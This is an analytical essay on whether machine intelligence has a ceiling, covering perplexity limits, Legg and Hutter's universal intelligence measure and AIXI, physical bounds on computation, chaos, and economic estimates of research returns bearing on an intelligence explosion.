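Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has a less obvious limit. Lower scores are better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as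 measured by perplexity.

Perplexity can't fall below a certain level, because even a perfect predictor can't be sure what a person will write next. To calculate perplexity, we average −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct word, and raise e to the power of the result. In the long run that average equals the entropy of the text (its inherent unpredictability) plus a penalty for the model's errors. Improving the model can reduce the penalty to zero but doesn't change the entropy.

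A model close to this floor could still become much more intelligent, because perplexity averages over all words and most words are easy to predict. Suppose one word in 100,000 depends on solving a hard problem, and a new model raises the probability of the right word in those cases from one in a thousand to almost one. That would be a breakthrough in reasoning, but it would lower perplexity by only about 0.007%.

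Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because this trial-and-error training can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

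## Is there a maximum intelligence, and how far above human level would it lie?

To show that intelligence itself has a maximum, and not only our tests of it, we need cases where we can prove that nothing better is possible. Games are the simplest such cases.

### Perfect play

Hutter uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a world with no room for an explosion. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe is easy to find. There are only 255,168 possible games, and a program that starts with no strategy can learn a perfect one by playing against itself.

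Chess also has a best way to play. A program could find it by following every line of play to the end of the game and choosing its moves on the assumption that the opponent always makes the most damaging reply. This method, called minimax search, is perfect in theory, but no real computer could finish the search. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to the maximum without ever reaching it.

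Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess has about 10^45 legal positions and Go about 10^170, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A maximum can therefore exist without affecting real players, because they run out of computing power long before reaching it.

### A score for every possible mind

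Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, extended this idea from single games to all tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the definition that Hutter favours, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any system that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person.
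- μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a whole world, that responds to the agent's actions and sends it rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. No environment gives out more than 1 in total, so V is between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
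- Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer program could simulate.

The weights follow Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence, so they give simple environments more weight.

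If one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that raises its reward in the simple environment by 0.1 adds 0.0125 to its score, almost 13 times what it would gain by going from complete failure to perfection in the complex one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess.

No agent can score above 1, since rewards never exceed 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The highest scorer is AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter hopes to use to study a society of superintelligent machines. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, giving simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it updates these weights and discards hypotheses that don't fit. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

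This makes AIXI the best agent on average, but a less intelligent agent can still do better in some environments. Legg and Hutter give the example of a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player says yes again, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

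### Why no machine can be AIXI

No program can compute AIXI's choices, because no program can compute K. To be sure that a description is the shortest, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can always determine which ones do.

Some uncomputable quantities can still guide practical work, because a program can keep revising its estimate until it settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when that has happened. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can do this for AIXI. One reason is that two actions may be equally good, and working out whether they are exactly equal can take forever. Accepting any action within a small margin of the best removes this problem, and Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that a program can approach by revising its estimates.

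A second paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), showed that ordinary programs can score as close to AIXI as we like. For example, if rewards after the first million steps count for very little, a program could store a list of what AIXI would do in those steps. No program reaches AIXI's score, so for any program there is another that scores slightly higher. The scale therefore has a top score but no most intelligent program, like the endless series of systems that scored 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

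Real machines also have to fit into a limited space. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, lists the Bekenstein bound among the limits on any intelligent system. Under this bound, a region of finite size and energy can contain only a finite amount of information. Only finitely many different machines can therefore fit into the region, so on any measure that gives each of them a finite score, at least one has the highest score.

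This argument for a maximum is simpler than the one based on AIXI, and it doesn't depend on Legg and Hutter's formula. It assumes that the matter and energy within reach are finite, and it doesn't show how high the maximum is.

### Where people stand on the scale

Nobody knows what a human would score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but find it hard to say how people would do in complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might score almost as high as people.

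Measuring how far people are from the top also poses a technical problem. The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Leike and Hutter showed that changing the reference machine can change the scores completely, even though it changes K by at most a fixed number of bits.

They choose a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world where any agent that departs from a certain policy, such as doing nothing, never gets any reward again. This world then has nearly all the weight, so an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. With a similar trick, they make an AIXI designed for an ordinary reference machine score close to the minimum.

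A maximum still exists whichever reference machine we use, but the choice determines which agent reaches it and how far below it other agents fall. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They may be right, and the rigged machines are clearly unnatural, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

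*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another difficulty. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 bits or fewer. A single 100-bit environment has a weight of about 10^−30. A machine could therefore become vastly better at some complicated science while its score barely changed.

For these reasons, the measure is better evidence that a maximum exists than that it is near. Hutter says that a maximum would "at face value" rule out an explosion, but he leaves open how far below it people are. If they are far below, they could still witness what looks to them like an intelligence explosion. If they are close, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, "but not incomprehensibly so".

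### Limits that might apply sooner

Machines may stop improving long before they get anywhere near AIXI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner would need to do experiments, could lose an unbalanced game and might face problems that nobody can predict.
- Resources: the Solar System has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
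- Hardware: the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- Algorithms: the best possible neural network may be less intelligent than some other kind of program on the same computer.
- Training data: existing data contains little about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- The starting system: flaws in the first AI system may stop the process before any of the other limits matter.

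Only the limit on intelligence itself applies to every possible mind. Engineers could get past a limit on silicon chips or neural networks by switching to another technology, if they or their machines can find one. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels, depending on the technology each started with. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would reach perfect rationality, since it might stop far short.

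How far neural networks can go is unclear, but Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical grounds for optimism. Training a large network to predict a very wide range of data can be viewed as roughly approximating how AIXI forms its beliefs, and adding planning would bring the network closer to a general agent. But they call these arguments incomplete and note that today's models are still weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

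Data could limit even a machine with an excellent algorithm and plenty of computing power. Hutter imagines speeding up an agent while its surroundings continue at the same speed. The agent has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but there may be a limit to how much it can work out from the same information. It would then have to wait for new data from experiments on living things or whole economies, which faster thinking would not shorten unless a simulation could replace them.

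### How much computing physics allows

Physicists have calculated some of the more distant limits. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules of energy, by Einstein's formula E = mc², and a system's energy limits how quickly it can switch from one state to another. Dividing the kilogram's energy by Planck's constant, a basic constant of quantum physics, gives a maximum of about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. This is called Bremermann's limit, after the mathematician and biophysicist Hans Bremermann.

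In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated more carefully that a one-kilogram computer filling one litre could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Hutter cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 for the human brain, so Lloyd's computer would be more than 10^34 times as fast. But it would have to turn all of its mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the calculation is weak evidence of what anyone could build.

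The physicist Rolf Landauer discovered a limit that is closer to engineering. Erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at this limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each arithmetic operation erases 1,000 bits, a machine running on the same power could perform 7 × 10^18 operations a second, between 700 and 7,000 times the estimates for the brain.

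Landauer's limit leaves a lot of room above human level, but much less than Lloyd's. The number of operations it allows rises with the power supply, and computers that avoid erasing information ("reversible" computers) could in principle raise it further by using less energy per operation.

The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a very large machine can work together. A signal needs at least 0.04 seconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and an ordinary processor completes more than 100 million cycles in that time. Such a computer would probably have to work more like a large organisation than a single mind.

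None of these figures is a limit on intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that calculating faster and more accurately than a person does not make an abacus or a computer more intelligent. Similarly, a cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*.

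To derive a limit on intelligence from a limit on computing, we would need to know how much intelligence each extra unit of computing adds. In tic-tac-toe, more computing soon stops improving play. Nobody knows how far it would keep helping in science or engineering. Having 10^34 times more computing could therefore lead to minds unimaginably far above ours, or to much smaller gains if the useful ideas run out.

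### Chaos and hard problems

Some sceptics accept that computers will become enormously more powerful but argue that this will hardly make them more intelligent. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan accordingly. It argues that exponentially better knowledge may only linearly increase how far ahead predictions reach, because many systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in measuring the present grow into large errors later.

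The paper demonstrates this with a simple equation that squares a number and subtracts 1.9, then does the same to the result once a second. Suppose the number is an object's position in metres. If we measure its starting position to within 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, our forecast stays reasonably accurate for 49 seconds. If we measure a million times more precisely, it stays reasonably accurate for 74 seconds.

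Errors in such a system grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. The time this takes is roughly

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

where ε is the initial error, Δ is the largest error we can tolerate and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time, about four seconds in this example. Measuring at the Planck length, which the paper takes as the smallest measurable distance, is 10^25 times more precise than measuring to the width of an atom, but the forecast reaches only 3.14 times as far.

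The same calculation for three bodies that attract one another by gravity gives a forecast 5.6 times as long. The paper also cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data or the forecaster. More intelligence will not remove these limits.

The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning, but this doesn't follow. Proving a theorem or designing a chip requires no forecast of a chaotic system. People can also control many things they can't predict far ahead. A pilot can keep correcting a plane's course without knowing how the air will move in ten minutes. And a small advantage can be worth a lot, as the paper says of a trading program that predicts five seconds further ahead than its rivals.

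The paper's second argument is that a faster computer can plan only slightly further ahead, because the number of possible sequences of moves grows exponentially with their length. The paper's test used the chess program Stockfish to search for the best next move in 100 unfinished games, with different limits on how many positions it could examine. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the number examined changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. Searching a billion positions was no more likely to find one of the best moves than searching eight million.

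But the paper defined the best moves as those Stockfish chose after a much longer search, so the experiment can't detect good moves that Stockfish would miss at any of these depths. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, a neural-network program, "crushed" Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. A different way of evaluating positions brought a large gain after more searching had brought only small ones, so the plateau was a limit of Stockfish's method, and the best possible play was well above it.

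If solving a puzzle with n unknowns by brute force takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more unknowns in the same time. Even Lloyd's computer could handle only about 115 more unknowns than a machine as fast as the brain.

These limits apply to the hardest cases, though, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. Some of the limits are also unproven. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that solving one standard logic puzzle requires exponentially growing time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it.

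They also admit that the known limits make it hard to say whether a superintelligent system could do any particular thing, such as "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### Estimates of the remaining room

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far AI could progress before it reaches physical limits. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute has doubled.

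The table shows their central estimates, which they describe as very rough. The last column combines these with recent growth rates that Genewein and colleagues report: about 3-fold a year for algorithms, 1.5-fold for hardware and 2.5-fold for investment in computing.

| Source of progress | Possible increase | What sets the limit | Years at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | The most efficient way of learning | 25 |
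| Chip technology | 10^6 | Landauer's limit | 34 |
| Chip production on Earth | 10^5 | Energy available on Earth | 13 |
| Chip production in space | a further 10^9 | The Sun's total output | 23 more |

Combined, the estimates in the first three rows imply that effective compute could grow by a factor of 10^23, and using the Sun's energy would raise this to 10^32. If manufacturers stay with the current type of technology, the estimate for chips falls to a factor of 100, so the ceiling on hardware could be far below the physical limit.

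Davidson and colleagues reach their software estimate in two steps. They assume that training the first AI system at the level of top human experts will take 10^29 operations. A human brain performing 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning, so matching its efficiency would cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 10^5. They estimate that a further factor of 10^7 might be possible beyond the brain's efficiency, "with very wide uncertainty".

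The first step is much more secure than the second, because the human brain already learns that efficiently, while no known system learns 10 million times as efficiently as a brain. The total also depends on the starting point. If the first system at expert level needed only 10^26 operations, the remaining room for software would be a factor of 10^9 instead of 10^12, although the estimate of how far software could surpass the brain would stay the same. That estimate may be too low, however, because it leaves out software improvements other than more efficient training.

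It is also unclear how much ability a given increase in effective compute would add. Davidson and colleagues observe that each thousandfold increase has recently brought an improvement about as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. If this continued, software alone would allow about four more such improvements, better chips would allow about two, and producing more chips would allow two to five. That would be an enormous change, but far less than "a factor of 10^32" suggests.

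Intelligence might not keep rising steadily as compute grows. Genewein and colleagues think ability could grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially if effective compute keeps growing exponentially. They also note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of compute to improve their score steadily. If learning methods have a similar problem, the last several tenfold increases in compute might add little intelligence.

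### Are people already near the top?

The neuroscientist Danko Nikolić, among others, thinks human intelligence is at or near the maximum. Hutter doubts this but says he can't rule it out. He points out that some human behaviour that once seemed irrational makes sense given what the person was trying to achieve, so people may be better at pursuing their goals than they appear.

Some evidence suggests that the human brain is close to a limit for brains. Scientific American describes several obstacles to making it more powerful. The brain already uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. A larger brain needs longer connections, which slow its signals unless the nerve fibres also get thicker. Doubling the width of a fibre doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster.

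Making the fibres thinner also helps only up to a point. Nerve cells produce their signals with valves that sometimes open by accident. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that fibres thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres contain so few valves that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. Some fibres in the human brain are already close to that size. Even so, Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit on what brains can do.

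These obstacles come from the materials evolution had to work with. A computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull, can draw megawatts of power, and sends signals more than a million times as fast as a nerve fibre does. Engineers can also abandon a design and start again, which evolution can't do. So people could be near the maximum intelligence for brains built from nerve cells and still be far below the maximum for machines.

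How close people are to the maximum also depends on the task. A child can play perfect tic-tac-toe, so no machine can do better. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Stockfish later became far stronger than Deep Blue, and then AlphaZero beat Stockfish. Even after champions had studied the game for centuries, at least three levels of play were possible above theirs.

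Results from 2026 greatly weaken the objection that chess is a narrow game that suits computers. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems proved that the equations for fluid flow, with an added outside force, can develop a finite-time singularity. Another AI proof settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the advantages of quantum computers. OpenAI's systems also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check.

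These proofs show that human mathematicians had not reached the limit of what is possible in their field, but not that the machines think better than people. The machines could also have succeeded by working faster, in larger numbers or at greater expense. A million copies of a good mathematician, each working for a century, might have found the same proofs. Whether the machines thought better or only did more thinking matters for an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense, which requires better thinking, but it matters much less for the practical effects.

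AI has also overtaken people at persuasion, even though a computer can't check whether an argument is persuasive the way it can check a proof. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Each of these results raises the lower bound on the ceiling, but none shows how far above that bound the ceiling is. In persuasion, the gap might be small. If a canvasser convinced one person in ten to donate and an AI system convinced three in ten, a perfect persuader could convince at most all ten, about 3.3 times as many as the AI.

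## Could progress stall below the upper limit, and what do measurements show?

Progress could stall far below the maximum if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so that the same effort produces smaller and smaller gains. Such diminishing returns are distinct from a maximum, and either can occur without the other. Drug companies, for example, may be far from the best possible medicines and still have to spend more on each new one.

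Chalmers gives the example of gains that halve with each generation: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, so a series that starts at human level would level off about 21% above it, even if physics allows minds a million times more intelligent. To achieve a hundredfold rise with gains that halve each time, the first machine would have to be about 5.5 times as intelligent as its maker.

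Walsh makes a similar point about a machine that can improve itself infinitely many times. If the first gain is half the starting level and each later gain is half the one before, the gains add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the machine's intelligence approaches twice its starting level but never reaches it.

Both examples assume that gains halve, and neither comes with evidence that they would. The limit rises steeply if they shrink more slowly. The table starts with a gain of 10% in each case:

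| Each gain, as a share of the one before | Highest level reached, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 98% | about 130 |
| 99% | about 17,000 |
| 100% | no limit |

At 98%, a hundredfold rise is still possible, but it takes about 144 generations instead of the 49 needed when every gain is 10%. So diminishing returns can stop an explosion, slow it or hardly affect it, depending on how quickly they set in.

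### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the fullest philosophical statement of the view that progress would slow too early for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the assumption that intelligence would keep growing quickly through several orders of magnitude.

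Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. US regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

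Computer chips are his example closest to AI. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell eighteenfold, but chipmakers kept up Moore's law, a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, by putting more labour and money into research.

Those figures can also support the opposite conclusion. An eighteenfold increase in research is about 4.2 doublings, and chips went through about 21 doublings in the same 43 years, so each doubling of research came with about five doublings of chip performance. Research productivity fell a long way, but progress would still have accelerated sharply if each doubling of chip performance had also doubled the research effort. Progress did not accelerate in this way because better chips do not produce more chip researchers.

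This comparison somewhat overstates what AI researchers could contribute, because the eighteenfold increase includes spending on equipment as well as labour, and they would supply only the labour. Still, falling productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion, because Thorstad's historical cases all involve human researchers, whose numbers did not rise automatically with each discovery.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the last tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He adds that improving hardware requires mining materials, building factories and supplying energy, and that transistors are already only about ten atoms across. These hardware constraints matter less for an explosion driven by better software on existing chips, although developing that software still requires computing power for experiments.

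He is right that the mere possibility of an explosion is not evidence that one will happen. He also makes two good criticisms of Chalmers, who supports his proportionality thesis by noting that Turing designed computers, while an average person would have designed none. First, this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Second, it concerns Turing's talent for design, which many equally intelligent people lacked.

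But Thorstad goes too far in saying it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. The evidence from drugs and chips is also limited to particular fields and periods, and it can't show how fast progress would be if the researchers themselves multiplied.

### Is designing machines like playing chess?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He points out that if the two grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil prospecting, in which exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear gains.

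Felten had used the chess record to build a model of self-improvement in his second post for Princeton CITP. He assumed that designing machines is like chess, so that a machine's performance as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and after a time T it has grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten, who has worked on the theory of how much computing different problems require, found such diminishing returns very plausible, though he accepted that nobody could know for sure.

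Felten's result depends on using Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Suppose a chess program gains 50 points whenever its computing power rises by 60%. Its odds of beating a fixed opponent then rise by a third each time, so they grow as roughly the 0.6th power of computing power. If a machine's speed as a designer followed these odds instead of the rating, its intelligence would grow roughly as T to the power 2.6. This is much faster than the growth Felten found, but it is still not an explosion.

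If the exponent were above 1, the same reasoning would give a singularity. The conclusion from the chess analogy therefore depends on the size of the exponent, which economists have a model for estimating.

### The standard model of research

In this model, the speed of progress depends on research effort, E, and on the present quality of AI software, A:

dA/dt = c E^λ A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

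growth rate of A = c E^λ / A^β

If effort stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises, as in the fishing problem. With β = 1, for example, it halves whenever A doubles.

To keep A growing at a steady rate, effort has to rise just fast enough for E^λ to keep pace with A^β. That means λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

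So we can estimate r, the returns to research, from two historical growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. This is how we got an r of about five from the chip figures above.

If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to software quality (E = kA), and the growth rate becomes c k^λ A^(λ−β). This creates the threshold at r = 1. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1 (exponential growth), and falls without reaching zero if r is below 1.

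That last case is easy to underrate. Suppose λ is 0.9, the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, and we ask how long A takes to double ten times, which is a rise of about a thousandfold:

| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 15% longer | 7.6 years |
| 0.9 | 1 | the same | 3.8 years |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 13% shorter | 2.2 years |

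If r is slightly below 1, software progress cannot accelerate, but software quality could still rise a thousandfold within eight years. Whether r is above or below 1 determines the long-run outcome but makes much less difference over the first few doublings.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, and progress by how much less computing a given result required in training. Tadepalli compares several such estimates with his own. They include a study of chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues and a study of computer vision by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden:

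| Estimate by | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only chess, Felten's example, has a central estimate below 1. But every range except the last includes 1, so we can't tell from most of these studies whether progress would speed up or slow down.

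Chan and colleagues describe several ways in which the estimates could be wrong. The most important reason they might be too high is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly reduces the computing power needed for large training runs but only slightly reduces it for small ones. If computing power stopped growing, improvements like that would help less.

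Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most leave out progress made after a model's initial training or in the tools around it. They also count researchers without adjusting for ability, though one much better researcher might achieve what many ordinary ones cannot.

If progress in language models depended partly on people in neighbouring fields, leaving them out of the count could raise or lower the estimate of r, depending on how fast their numbers grew. Economists have also mostly tested the model on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

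### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli argues that the standard model is wrong to treat researchers as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and he separates two kinds of progress that the standard model merges.

The first is *efficiency*, which is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform. The second is *capability*, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. He assumes that tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another.

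Efficiency alone is not enough because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI can perform a share α of the tasks, and its labour on them becomes unlimited, total research can rise by a factor of at most

(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With α at 90% and no replacement at all (σ = 0), the factor is 10, the same as in Thorstad's example. With Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, it is about 370. Thorstad's tenfold limit is therefore the strictest case, and in either case the limit rises as AI takes over more of the tasks.

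Greater capability alone isn't enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

An explosion thus requires the returns on both kinds of progress to exceed 1, and Tadepalli estimates each from recent data. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. He bases this figure mainly on the falling amount of computing that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates based on training. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate (0.92) by that of the second (0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

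There is no complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability indirectly from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than to more computing power. He arrives at capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

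Both central estimates exceed 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of simulations that produced one, and it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

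The capability estimate is more doubtful than its high value suggests. It assumes that longer tasks are simply harder ones, and that the pattern in METR's software tasks also holds for research as a whole. Work that requires judgement may be hard to automate even when it is short.

The efficiency estimate depends mostly on how fast efficiency grows, which is disputed. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest. In calculating a tenfold speed-up, Chan and colleagues assume that software improvements double efficiency every 4.5 months. Putting that rate into Tadepalli's formula would double his efficiency returns to about 2.1. But their figure is for training, and his formula requires the efficiency of running a trained model, which determines how many automated researchers the chips can support.

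### Would computing power run short?

Tadepalli's simulations leave out another possible obstacle, which is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. His model covers only the computing that runs the automated researchers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments. Better researchers might design more informative experiments or learn more from small ones. But they might also have thousands of good ideas and too little computing to find out which ones work.

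Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, the same kind of number as Tadepalli's σ. Labour can increasingly replace computing if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and labour and computing start out equally important, even infinitely many researchers would only double total research effort with a fixed amount of computing. This speed-up would happen once, and an explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

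To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes.

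Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. In the first, research depends on total computing, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. In the second, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The estimate in this version is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

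Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing for most of these years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second version, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The first version also has a problem, because if total computing were what mattered, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

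The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were always good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many tests, which would be a large but fixed gain. To keep removing the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and that nobody knows how much further this can go.

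Data and time are also possible obstacles. The amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028, although models can now learn from their own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. Training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them.

### What AI has contributed so far

All these estimates use data from a period when people did most of the research. Researchers can now observe directly what happens as AI takes over some of that work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The figures also show that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

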